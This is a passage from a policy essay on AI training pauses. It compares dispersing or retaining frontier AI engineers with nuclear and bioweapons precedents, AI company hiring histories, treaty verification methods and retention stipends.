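Los Alamos could also call back people who had left. It kept many of them as consultants, and in August 1946 it brought 57 consultants together with staff from all the project's laboratories. Staff numbers recovered from about 1,200 in 1946 to 3,000 in 1954, and senior wartime scientists returned, sometimes for months at a time, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). Most had gone to universities in the same country, where they kept up their physics and were easy to reach. An AI engineer who moved to an American university during a pause might be as easy to call back, but one who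 took a job in another country might not.

### How Britain rebuilt the bomb

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and nearly all had left by the end of 1946. The break-up that weakened the American laboratory therefore also gave Britain its own experienced weapons scientists. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* explains that the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, made passing secret nuclear data to other countries punishable by death. Britain nevertheless decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one off the west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, according to *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

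*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) examines what the British could and couldn't reconstruct. The two sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by working together. If weapons designers stopped work for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge could die out. Their successors would then have to reinvent the bomb, at least partly, even with all the old documents.

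Under an agreement with the Americans, the British team had left its written records at Los Alamos. Back home, its former members wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the laboratory's work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs helped most, because spying for the Soviet Union had led him to memorise a great deal and take papers with him. The team could list the parts of the bomb and explain how they worked together.

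Making the parts was much harder. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that wouldn't dissolve in molten plutonium or react with it. Chemists had to work out again how to produce and handle polonium, a highly radioactive element used in the device that started the chain reaction. The shaped explosive charges around the core shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The team also changed the core design twice, the first time because of worries about the safety of assembling the bomb in flight, so the bomb Britain tested was not a copy.

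Planners in 1944 expected an atomic research establishment covering both reactors and weapons to need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The programme took five years, longer than the original project.

About twenty people who had worked in different parts of Los Alamos could remember what the finished object looked like but not every step in making it, because nobody had needed to know them all. An AI company started by twenty people from different parts of a frontier team would probably have similar gaps, though it could hire specialists to fill them as long as other companies were still training people.

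### What other bomb programmes add

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compare the British programme with others that had different mixtures of documents and experienced people.

| Programme | Documents and equipment | People with bomb experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Detailed diagram and description from Fuchs | None from the American project | First test after four years |
| Britain | Manual written from memory, some papers taken by Fuchs | More than 20 | First test after five years |
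| Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory | Full access to Los Alamos records | Few | Three disappointing tests, then a success after two and a half years |
| Pakistan | Reportedly a proven Chinese design | Unknown | Several years to master the implosion system |
| Iraq | Published research, specialised computer programs and purchased machinery | Very few | No finished design by 1991, after about 15 years |

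Differences in resources may help explain why the Soviet Union appears to have done better with documents than Britain did with people. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while British government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff and the country had less money for plutonium. Every programme in the table except Livermore also had to make its own nuclear material, or try to, so the total time is a poor measure of how long the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to draw any conclusion in months or years.

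Livermore is a useful comparison because it could get nuclear material and documents from the American programme. Its first two devices fizzled in 1953, and its first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, produced less than a tenth of its expected yield. A shortage of experienced people probably contributed, but Livermore had also chosen unfamiliar designs, which would have been risky for anyone, instead of copying Los Alamos.

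Iraq's nuclear weapons program is the closest parallel to a government that buys chips without having a team. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press for making explosive charges, and had plenty of computing power, but lacked skilled personnel. Losing equipment also held the program back, since Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and left it with a harder route to nuclear material.

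The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed put great weight on personal judgement. They estimated that a recruit took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. Some designers worried about a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much the country depended on their experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but note that the designers who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered.

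But the article also gives evidence that later programmes could have an easier task than the first. Their scientists knew that a bomb would work, so they didn't have to spread their effort over as many approaches as the Americans had. They could learn related skills from nuclear power or from making conventional weapons. A crude bomb might also need less skill than any design that a government has actually built. AI companies are in a similar position, since everyone now knows that training very large models on text works, and much of the basic method is public.

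An AI team can also put more of its know-how into files than a bomb laboratory could. Someone who copies a model's parameters has the working model, whereas someone with a bomb design still has to cast plutonium. The nuclear cases therefore probably overstate how much AI know-how disappears when a team breaks up. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament requires governments to unravel a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. Similarly, scattering AI engineers while leaving their chips and companies in place would deal with only one part of the system.

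### The laid-off staff in South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and cancelled the programme in 1989. President F. W. de Klerk revealed it to parliament in March 1993, and international inspectors confirmed in August 1994 that the bombs no longer existed, according to South African History Online. The programme was small and could make one or two weapons a year at its peak, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

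The government also cut its civilian nuclear spending. The state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation shrank from 8,200 employees to 2,900 in about four years. Sixteen scientists who lost their jobs in the nuclear and missile programmes threatened to reveal secrets unless they received severance pay. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a telegram of 15 April, reported the threat to Washington. According to an American intelligence report in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents, the scientists also threatened to name foreign suppliers of specialised equipment.

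They wanted money for their silence and were not offering to build a bomb for someone else. There is no public evidence that any of the 16 sold a weapon design. But their threat shows that a single unhappy employee can reveal a list of suppliers in an afternoon without help from former colleagues, whereas building a bomb takes a team. At an AI company, one person might leak an unpublished training method or a copy of a model's parameters.

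Some South African expertise did spread later, through contractors. In 2004 South African police arrested Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges. They were engineers at a firm that had supplied the country's uranium enrichment programme, so a list of laid-off weapons scientists would not have included them. They had helped arrange equipment for Libya's secret enrichment plant as part of the network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and both later pleaded guilty.

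Most of the remaining nuclear staff had to find commercial uses for their technology. *SA nuclear's golden lining* (2017), a reader's letter in South Africa's BusinessLIVE, describes them as highly motivated and commercially successful within five years. A letter from an admirer of the programme is weak evidence, but it fits with South Africa later becoming a major supplier of radioactive material for medical scans.

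### AI companies built by people who moved

The nuclear cases mostly involve governments that were trying to keep knowledge from spreading. AI researchers have moved much more freely, and several groups have built strong models soon after leaving their old employers.

| Company | People who moved | Money | Computing power | Time to a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a dozen from OpenAI | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 | Rented | About 18 months to an unreleased first Claude, three years to match the frontier |
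| xAI | Eleven researchers from several labs, with Elon Musk | $12 billion during 2024 | Rented at first, then its own 100,000-chip data centre | 13 months to Grok-2, 19 months to Grok 3 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 30 at launch, many from OpenAI | $2 billion in 2025 | Rented | No large model of its own in its first year |
| Meta | About 50 recruits in mid-2025, from OpenAI, Google and others | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, plus very large pay offers | Already among the world's largest | About nine months to Muse Spark |

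Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's methods unusually well. Dario Amodei had led its research, Tom Brown was the first author of its GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan had worked on how performance improves with the size of a training run. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. Anthropic caught up with GPT-4 in March 2024. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about a year and a half after the group left. The departures evidently did not stop OpenAI, but it could hire replacements from a growing field and give them frontier work at once, and it could do neither during a training pause.

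It is harder to tell what the recruits contributed at xAI. The company was announced in July 2023 and released Grok-2 thirteen months later. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was close to the best models of the time, but Musk said it had taken about ten times as much computation as Grok-2. A less experienced team might have achieved much of that improvement with the same chips. By early 2026 at least half of the twelve founders had left, but xAI was still releasing models. Either the founders had taught enough people by then, or the company had come to depend more on its data centres than on the founders.

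The experience of Thinking Machines Lab suggests talent and money are not always enough. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with some of the industry's best-known researchers. Its first product, released that October, helped customers adapt models that other companies published. That may have been a commercial choice rather than a failure to train a model. Several founders left within a year, some to return to OpenAI.

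Only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper, published in 2023, were still at the company by the spring of 2025, according to Business Insider. Two of those who left helped to found Mistral in Paris, which released its first model within about five months of its founding. Meta trained a strong Llama 3 despite many of these departures, but Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Meta then recruited Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and offered some researchers packages that press reports valued at more than $100 million.

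Muse Spark followed on 8 April 2026, according to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). It came close to the leading models on general tests, though Meta acknowledged that it lagged in coding and in long tasks done independently. Meta also said its new methods could match Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the computation. If so, the gain did not come only from extra chips. But this is Meta's own claim, and the recruits may not explain all of the gain, because other companies had published better methods in the meantime and the recruits joined a large existing staff. Meta resembles the group in the earlier example that was already competent at nine tasks out of ten.

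DeepSeek is a useful check on all four. It became a separate company in Hangzhou in July 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that nobody who built its second model had come back from overseas. Its parent, an investment fund, had already bought about 10,000 advanced chips. DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the frontier, in December 2024, after 17 months, which is about as long as xAI took with its recruits from leading companies. DeepSeek learned from American publications and perhaps from the outputs of American models, but a capable group with enough chips can evidently get near the frontier without hiring anyone from the companies already there.

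It is difficult to measure how much know-how spreads through people, because every fast entrant also had chips and money, and the companies that hired the most sought-after researchers usually had the most of both. Researchers also prefer to join companies that already look likely to succeed. The cases support only the conclusion that experienced recruits can help a well-equipped company reach the frontier in one to three years. They give no reliable estimate of how long the same company would have taken without them.

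### When a whole team threatens to leave

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had said it would hire them all. Microsoft owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had broad rights to use the company's technology. The board gave way, and Altman returned within a week.

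The OpenAI staff never moved to Microsoft, so the episode cannot show how quickly the team would have resumed work. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning, and the employees had a financial reason to sign because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Still, Microsoft could have offered them most of what they needed in one place, and they would have kept the skills they had as a team. If a government stopped supporting a frontier team, one foreign employer might hire all its members, even if the government expected them to scatter among banks and universities.

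### Rivals still training, or a ban everywhere

The AI companies in these cases hired researchers to train more powerful models, which was legal. If only one country paused, as the Sanders and Casar bill proposes, its engineers could still do this work abroad. A company in London, Beijing or Abu Dhabi could put a Californian engineer to work on its newest model within weeks. The engineer would stay in practice and learn new methods, and might well help a competitor overtake the paused company.

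Under a worldwide ban, lawful employers could use only part of what the engineers know. A bank would gain a strong programmer but would have no reason to ask how to keep 50,000 chips working on one training run, and a university could not let the engineer continue restricted research. Much less know-how would spread, while the old team's joint skill would still decay. Dispersal would come closer to giving its supporters what they want, a slower restart without stronger competitors.

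Some knowledge would still spread, and with the whole field halted, it would keep its value for longer. The engineers would also be cheaper to recruit. Someone who earned $1 million a year at a frontier company might now earn $200,000 at a bank. An employer willing to break the ban would have to offer enough to make up for the legal risk, but would no longer have to compete with the $1 million. Western governments had a similar worry about unpaid Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

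Like Iraq, most secret employers would have equipment and perhaps one or two experts but no complete team. The exceptions would be organisations that already had chips and competent staff for lawful reasons, such as cloud companies running existing models, national laboratories, and developers training models below the size limit. One former frontier engineer could supply much of what such an organisation lacked, and it could hire the engineer openly for permitted work.

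## How inspectors could watch one team or thousands of individuals

A cloud company can hire a former frontier engineer for permitted work without either of them breaking a rule. The verification authority, the body that checks whether states and companies keep to an agreement, would still want some idea of what the engineer does there, as it would for any frontier team that stayed together. One team in one building would often be much easier to watch than several thousand people in several thousand jobs, but a lot depends on who is breaking the agreement.

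*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the MIRI draft's first author, describes 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing restricted research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. For a government deciding whether to keep a team together, it is more useful to sort the mechanisms by whether they apply only to known organisations or also to people working alone.

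### Tools that need a known organisation

The verification authority could put full-time auditors inside companies such as OpenAI, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors would mostly see people typing, which is harder to interpret than whether a valve is open, so they would have to understand the research well. Many of the people who do are former colleagues of those they would be auditing.

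AI systems could do much of the reading instead. They would scan a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only signs of restricted research, so inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security holes. Scher warns that inspectors would have to be sure the review covered all the code every time, and that the reviewing system would have to be competent and hard to trick.

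A company could also have several employees, say five from different divisions, regularly sign a statement that they know of no restricted research. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has similarly required chief executives and finance directors to certify their company's financial reports, with penalties for false statements. The employees' statements would cost very little, but Scher thinks they would fail against a highly competent violator, who could choose signatories who knew nothing or were willing to lie.

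Keeping records would burden a company less than hosting resident auditors. The company would keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of what its chips ran, and give inspectors whatever they requested. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, already requires states to declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors. Records are weaker evidence than resident auditors could gather, because the company writes them itself. It could store its code in a cryptographically signed ledger, which would make later changes visible.

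Researchers might also have to register their plans before starting work, as doctors do for clinical trials. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it hard for anyone who ran an unregistered project to claim they had misread the rules.

None of these measures would work on three former colleagues working in a rented flat, because they have no auditor, no records and nobody to sign a statement.

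### Tools that also reach individuals

Inspectors can interview people wherever they work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but the researcher's own government would be present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead proposes neutral locations and safety guarantees, and rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

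*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a group may struggle to lie convincingly in interviews, since its members have to tell the same story. Someone who worked alone has nobody to contradict them, so interviews probably work better on members of a team, even one that has disbanded.

Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 50 out of 5,000 engineers are breaking a research ban, and a test catches 80 percent of liars but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. It would flag 40 violators and 495 innocent engineers. Scher would still sponsor research into better lie detection, since even a weak signal can prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research,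 because governments could abuse a lie detector that worked.

Whistleblowers may be the most valuable source on covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so the reward would have to come from a fund that other governments had filled in advance. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

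*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people in other industries blew the whistle. At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers, and four received death threats. Because the sample contains only well-known cases in which the report succeeded, it cannot show how many people noticed something and kept quiet.

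Their figures on timing matter most for a training pause. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half of them began by telling someone inside the organisation. Even so, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end. The proposal that circulated before the September summit aimed to keep a violator two to three years away from a dangerous capability, so a whistleblower as slow as the typical one in this sample might report too late.

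Some people may stay silent because they fear being identified. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) looks for reporting systems that protect each reporter while still helping inspectors decide where to go. For example, if inspectors also visited sites at random, a visit would not prove that anyone had talked. That would protect a member of a large team quite well but a member of a group of four much less, because the other three can usually work out who reported.

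Governments would also use their own intelligence services. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 accepted such monitoring and forbade each side to interfere with it. Agencies might notice someone renting chips or hiring specialists. Monitoring AI research would be harder than monitoring weapons programmes, because it has little physical presence beyond data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few chips. An agreement could also allow searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

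### Why large teams leak

Large teams are hard to keep quiet for a simple reason. If each of n insiders has a probability p of reporting a violation in a given year, and each decides independently, the probability that at least one of them reports is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, a team of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of exposure each year, and a group of 10 has about a 10 percent chance. A team of 300 is realistic. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, excluding Microsoft's staff and probably many others who could have noticed something, such as data centre workers.

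But the 1 percent is only an assumption. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated the rate from three real secrets that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance programme, unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The estimates ran from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year, far below 1 percent.

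| Chance that each insider reports in a year | Team of 300, one year | Team of 300, five years | Group of 10, one year | Group of 10, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 95% | Almost 100% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.025% (highest estimate from the three scandals) | 7% | 31% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.0004% (lowest estimate) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.02% |

Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies fail, so he deliberately made his rates low. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, though far fewer knew about it. If only a dozen had known, the same method would give a rate of about 1 percent. But he could study only secrets that came out, and people who kept theirs for good presumably had lower rates. A programme that offered money, asylum and regular private meetings with inspectors should raise the rate, but nobody knows by how much.

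The assumption that people decide independently is more doubtful than the rate. Members of a team share an employer, a salary scale and often a view of whether the work is right. Suppose half of all teams of 300 are so loyal that nobody would report a violation, and each member of the other teams has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance that inspectors hear about a violation within a year falls from 95 percent to about 50. If nine teams in ten are loyal and each member of the tenth has a 10 percent chance of reporting, the chance that inspectors hear falls to 10 percent, no better than for the independent group of 10. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the loyal teams still won't report.

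Violators can also choose whom to tell. Baker and colleagues think the main weakness of all methods that depend on people is that a violator could use a small, well-vetted and closely watched group. A company hiding restricted research from its own government would currently struggle to assemble such a group. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a manager could not safely assume that a whole team would go along with breaking a pause. A government could do it more easily because it can search a much larger population for people who agree with it.

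### When a government orders the violation

Someone who reports a company's crime can expect some protection from the state. But if the state ordered the crime, the person who reports it may go to prison for treason, and colleagues who keep quiet may feel they are serving their country. The penalties meant to deter restricted research then fall on the people who report it.

The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories that developed and produced them. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites at its height, though other counts are lower. Civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15 percent of the work at any site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik,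 the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

Many of those 50,000 worked in garages and workshops and may have known little. If 10,000 people on average understood what the programme was for over 15 years, there was one decisive defection in 150,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI team of 300 would have about a 0.2 percent chance of exposure each year.

This probably overstates how safe such a secret would be under an AI agreement. The biological weapons convention had no inspectors and no channel for whistleblowers. Western governments also missed a large hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. That year, a senior British official described the biological threat as nebulous. Davis, who had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, blames governments' preoccupation with nuclear weapons. Inspectors searching for such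 a programme might have found Biopreparat years earlier.

The nuclear record is more encouraging. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international inspectors, with help from national intelligence services, made undetected proliferation unlikely for much of the period after the Cold War. But they could look for reactors and enrichment plants. The AI equivalent is a large data centre, and the early stages of research give inspectors nothing comparable to look for.

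Interviews may be of little use when the host government is hostile, as Iraq's was. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to admit United Nations inspectors, but it denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Davis reports that in 1999 the inspectors still had no confidence that the programme had ended. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them soon after the 1991 war. Iraqi scientists had been saying so, but nobody could rely on their statements because their government punished disclosure. Inspectors who interview a state's AI researchers may likewise miss lies and later disbelieve researchers who are telling the truth.

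To address this problem directly, Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to take part in a secret AI project, even on a superior's orders. The nearest precedent is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would help if a ministry or an army laboratory had acted on its own, but not if the leader making it had ordered the project.

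### What a few experts could do with a few chips

How much people could achieve without inspectors noticing depends partly on how many chips they need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, another author of the MIRI draft, identified 36 advances in pre-training methods used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett read the paper that introduced each advance and worked out how much computation its experiments had used and how powerful the chips were.

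About half of the 36 advances would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on one machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. A quarter of the advances needed almost no computation in total, because they only perform the same calculation more efficiently, but some of these needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among chips during training, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

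The MIRI draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so inspectors could miss a good deal of restricted research. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight chips in the world. Catching someone with so few chips would depend on a tip from a colleague or landlord, or on a careless message.

Barnett's figures probably understate the hardware that research needs, because they come from published experiments and mostly omit failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled in computing power each year, and if that continued, the median advance in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. The trend might not hold during a pause, since researchers who were short of chips would presumably find ways to use fewer.

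A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may make it worse. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, said in a 2025 interview that many ideas that work well in small experiments scale poorly. Other research has found that several of the most important advances have different effects at small and large scale. It is unclear how much a shortage of computation holds back frontier research, because the companies that know have not published enough to settle the question.

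A few dispersed experts would have serious difficulty testing their ideas at scale. Three former colleagues with eight chips might well find a better training method, but they could not train a large model or be sure that the method worked for one. If they took it to a large monitored cluster, inspectors could check the training code for techniques that were unknown before the halt. That check might catch an illegal technique when someone tried to use it, even if inspectors had missed the months of research behind it.

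A secret state project could do its own testing. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. By the draft's arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would need about five weeks for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Such a run is well short of the 2026 frontier but large enough to test many new methods, and a state could continue testing for years. The state could also buy or steal ideas from dispersed experts who could not test them. It would still need experienced people to run the project, and an intact team on its own territory would be the obvious source.

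Scher expects that making restricted research a crime would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this estimate informal, speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. He can cite general research on how punishment deters crime but has no data on AI researchers. Scher and colleagues counted 5,000 technical staff, so a reduction of that size would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people at work.

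Five hundred people working in pairs around the world would be far less dangerous than 500 in one building, who could be a complete frontier team. The people who carried on would disproportionately be those committed to their cause or working for a government that had promised to protect them. Penalties would barely matter to people with that protection, so a state project might keep nearly all its staff even if Scher were right about everyone else.

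### Where an intact team is easier to watch

Interviewing every dispersed engineer once a year would not take many inspectors. An inspector who interviewed one person every working day would see about 220 a year, so 23 inspectors could cover all 5,000 engineers. They would first need some kind of employment monitoring to find everyone, and permission to work in dozens of countries. The bigger problem is that a yearly conversation would tell them little. If a team stayed together, they could compare what one person said with the code, the chip logs and the accounts of several colleagues.

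Resident auditors would also notice when people went missing. If 40 of the best engineers in a company of 600 stopped coming to work, the auditors would know within days. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Former colleagues scattered among banks and hospitals would publish little anyway, so their silence would not stand out, and none of their new employers would think it odd if one of them resigned.

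The case for keeping teams together holds fairly well when the violator is a company, or some of its staff, and the government wants the pause to work. Inspectors would have legal authority, and employees could report violations safely.

This argument is much weaker when the government is the violator. Foreign inspectors would see only what the state let them see, and permitted work on medical models could hide restricted research, as vaccine production hid biological weapons work at Biopreparat. The state would have the names, salaries and work histories of everyone it needed. It could move a few dozen chosen people to another site and explain their absence as sick leave, retirement or military service.

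A government that had let its team disperse would have to recruit again, and the people who refused could report it. If it approached 100 former engineers and 40 refused, those 40 would know that a project existed without being part of it. If each had the assumed 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about a one in three chance each year that at least one did. Some might also be living abroad, where their old government could not easily threaten them. However, the engineers who agreed could be the most loyal, and a careful recruiter would not explain the job until late in the conversation.

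The US and Chinese governments would worry mainly about each other. Each would say that its own intact team was easy to monitor, but the other would have reason to doubt this unless its inspectors worked in the laboratories and could meet staff alone. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors because a state can intercept a hotline more easily than it can prevent a scheduled meeting. A state that breaks the agreement could also refuse the meetings, but the refusal would at least warn the other side, which could then decide how long to wait before responding.

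### The privacy objection

The features that make these methods effective, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces without personal phones, also make them dangerous if misused. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to spy on people more widely, and that companies could lose secrets to inspectors. A government that already persecutes dissidents could easily label them suspected AI researchers.

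The objection is weaker for intact teams. Someone who stays at a frontier company could accept monitoring as a condition of a well-paid job, as people with security clearances do, and it would mostly be limited to the office. A dispersed engineer who works for a hospital hasn't agreed to be monitored, and monitoring software on their work computer might expose patients' records. An agreement could last for decades, so a 30-year-old might face interviews until retirement. Ending the checks after a few years would be fairer, but the engineer's knowledge might still be valuable.

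Several safeguards could make monitoring less intrusive. Automated reviews could pass only suspected violations to a human, and interviewers could keep to a short, agreed list of questions. Whistleblower programmes intrude very little, since people choose to come forward. Search warrants could require approval from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. These safeguards would reduce the harm much more in countries with independent courts than in those without them.

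Scher and colleagues also answer that their agreement would carry less risk of authoritarianism than the present course. If a private company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, one to ten people might control it. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons. Broad existing powers are a poor reason to add more. The comparison with superintelligence is a stronger argument, but it will persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is a real prospect and that an agreement could prevent it. Readers who doubt either will mainly see a new system for tracking scientists, and might accept auditors in company offices but not checks on people who have left.

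## Paying engineers to stay and giving them other work

Inspectors can watch an intact team fairly easily, but only while its members want to stay. Money or interesting work might persuade them. Engineers would receive a retention stipend on condition that they stay with their employer or accept monitoring during the pause. Nobody has yet paid AI engineers on those terms. The closest precedent is a programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists. The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of what other work a frontier team can do.

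### Who would pay, and on what terms

The simplest arrangement is for employers to keep paying their engineers. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep selling access to its existing models, so it would still have income, and it already knows whom it employs. But its shareholders would soon ask why it was keeping hundreds of specialists in training methods with no models to train. A government that wanted those people to stay would probably have to cover part of their pay. Some of that money would go to engineers the company would have kept anyway, and the government could not easily tell which ones.

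An international fund could instead pay engineers in every country on the same terms. The verification authority could then withhold pay from an engineer who refused an interview. The difficulty is political, since American voters might not want to pay Chinese AI researchers, or the other way round.

The payer would also have to decide who qualifies. A stipend for all 5,000 or so technical staff would go to many people who could not restart a training run, while one for only the few hundred whom Scher and colleagues consider critical would leave everyone else free to go. In either case, the list needs a cut-off date before the agreement, or companies could hire people just to put them on it. Contributor lists in published papers would help because companies wrote them before anyone could be paid for being on them, though not every company publishes full lists.

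In return, an engineer might promise to do no restricted research, to report any change of job and to meet inspectors. The payer could hold back some of the money to give the engineer a reason to keep the promise. Suppose the stipend is $1 million a year and the payer releases 30 percent of each year's money three years late. After three years in the scheme, an engineer would always have $900,000 at stake, and anyone recruiting for a secret project would have to make up the loss. Holding the money until the pause ends would be stricter but might work less well, because a 50-year-old might never receive it if the pause lasts decades.

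A government might put several years' money into a trust at the start to protect the stipend from budget disputes. A state's withdrawal from the agreement is harder to plan for. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice. If an international fund stopped paying the engineers when their state gave notice, it would release them to their government a year before the withdrawal took effect. If it kept paying, it would be helping to hold together the team that the state intended to use. Either way, the state could pay the engineers itself.

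The stipend needed to keep engineers depends mostly on what they could earn elsewhere. If the whole world has stopped training, the alternative may be a $200,000 job at a bank. An engineer who is eager to be there when training resumes might stay for less, while one who hates being idle and under observation would want more. If foreign companies are still training, the alternative is a frontier salary, and the stipend has to come close to matching it.

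### Shares, and the incentive never to pause

Frontier companies pay their staff much of their income in shares or options, whose price reflects what investors expect the company to earn from future models. A pause could therefore cut an engineer's wealth on the day it began, even if their salary continued.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about a single company that voluntarily pauses when its models reach some danger threshold. The people who build frontier models tend to have high status and old connections inside the company, so they can mobilise their colleagues. A sudden pause would leave many of them without a role. They might revolt, as OpenAI's staff did when the board dismissed Sam Altman, or take their skills to a competitor that was still training. Managers can foresee this, so they have a strong reason never to pause, and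 any company that pauses anyway will lose staff to companies that don't. Those departures also help more companies reach the danger threshold.

The proposed remedies would cost little compared with a revolt. A company could warn staff early, perhaps by running an internal market where they bet on whether a pause will come. It could keep a current plan for who would do what, and offer other projects or several years of paid time off. The writer admits knowing almost nothing about how these companies govern themselves, and assumes that they have no real plans for a pause.

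Several replies add to the argument or attack it. One points out that cash pay keeps its value when a company stops frontier work, while a share in future profits doesn't, and another suggests that companies buy back their employees' shares. *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab*, also on LessWrong, proposes the cheaper step of having someone sit down with each new employee and explain that the company expects to pause one day and that their equity might then collapse.

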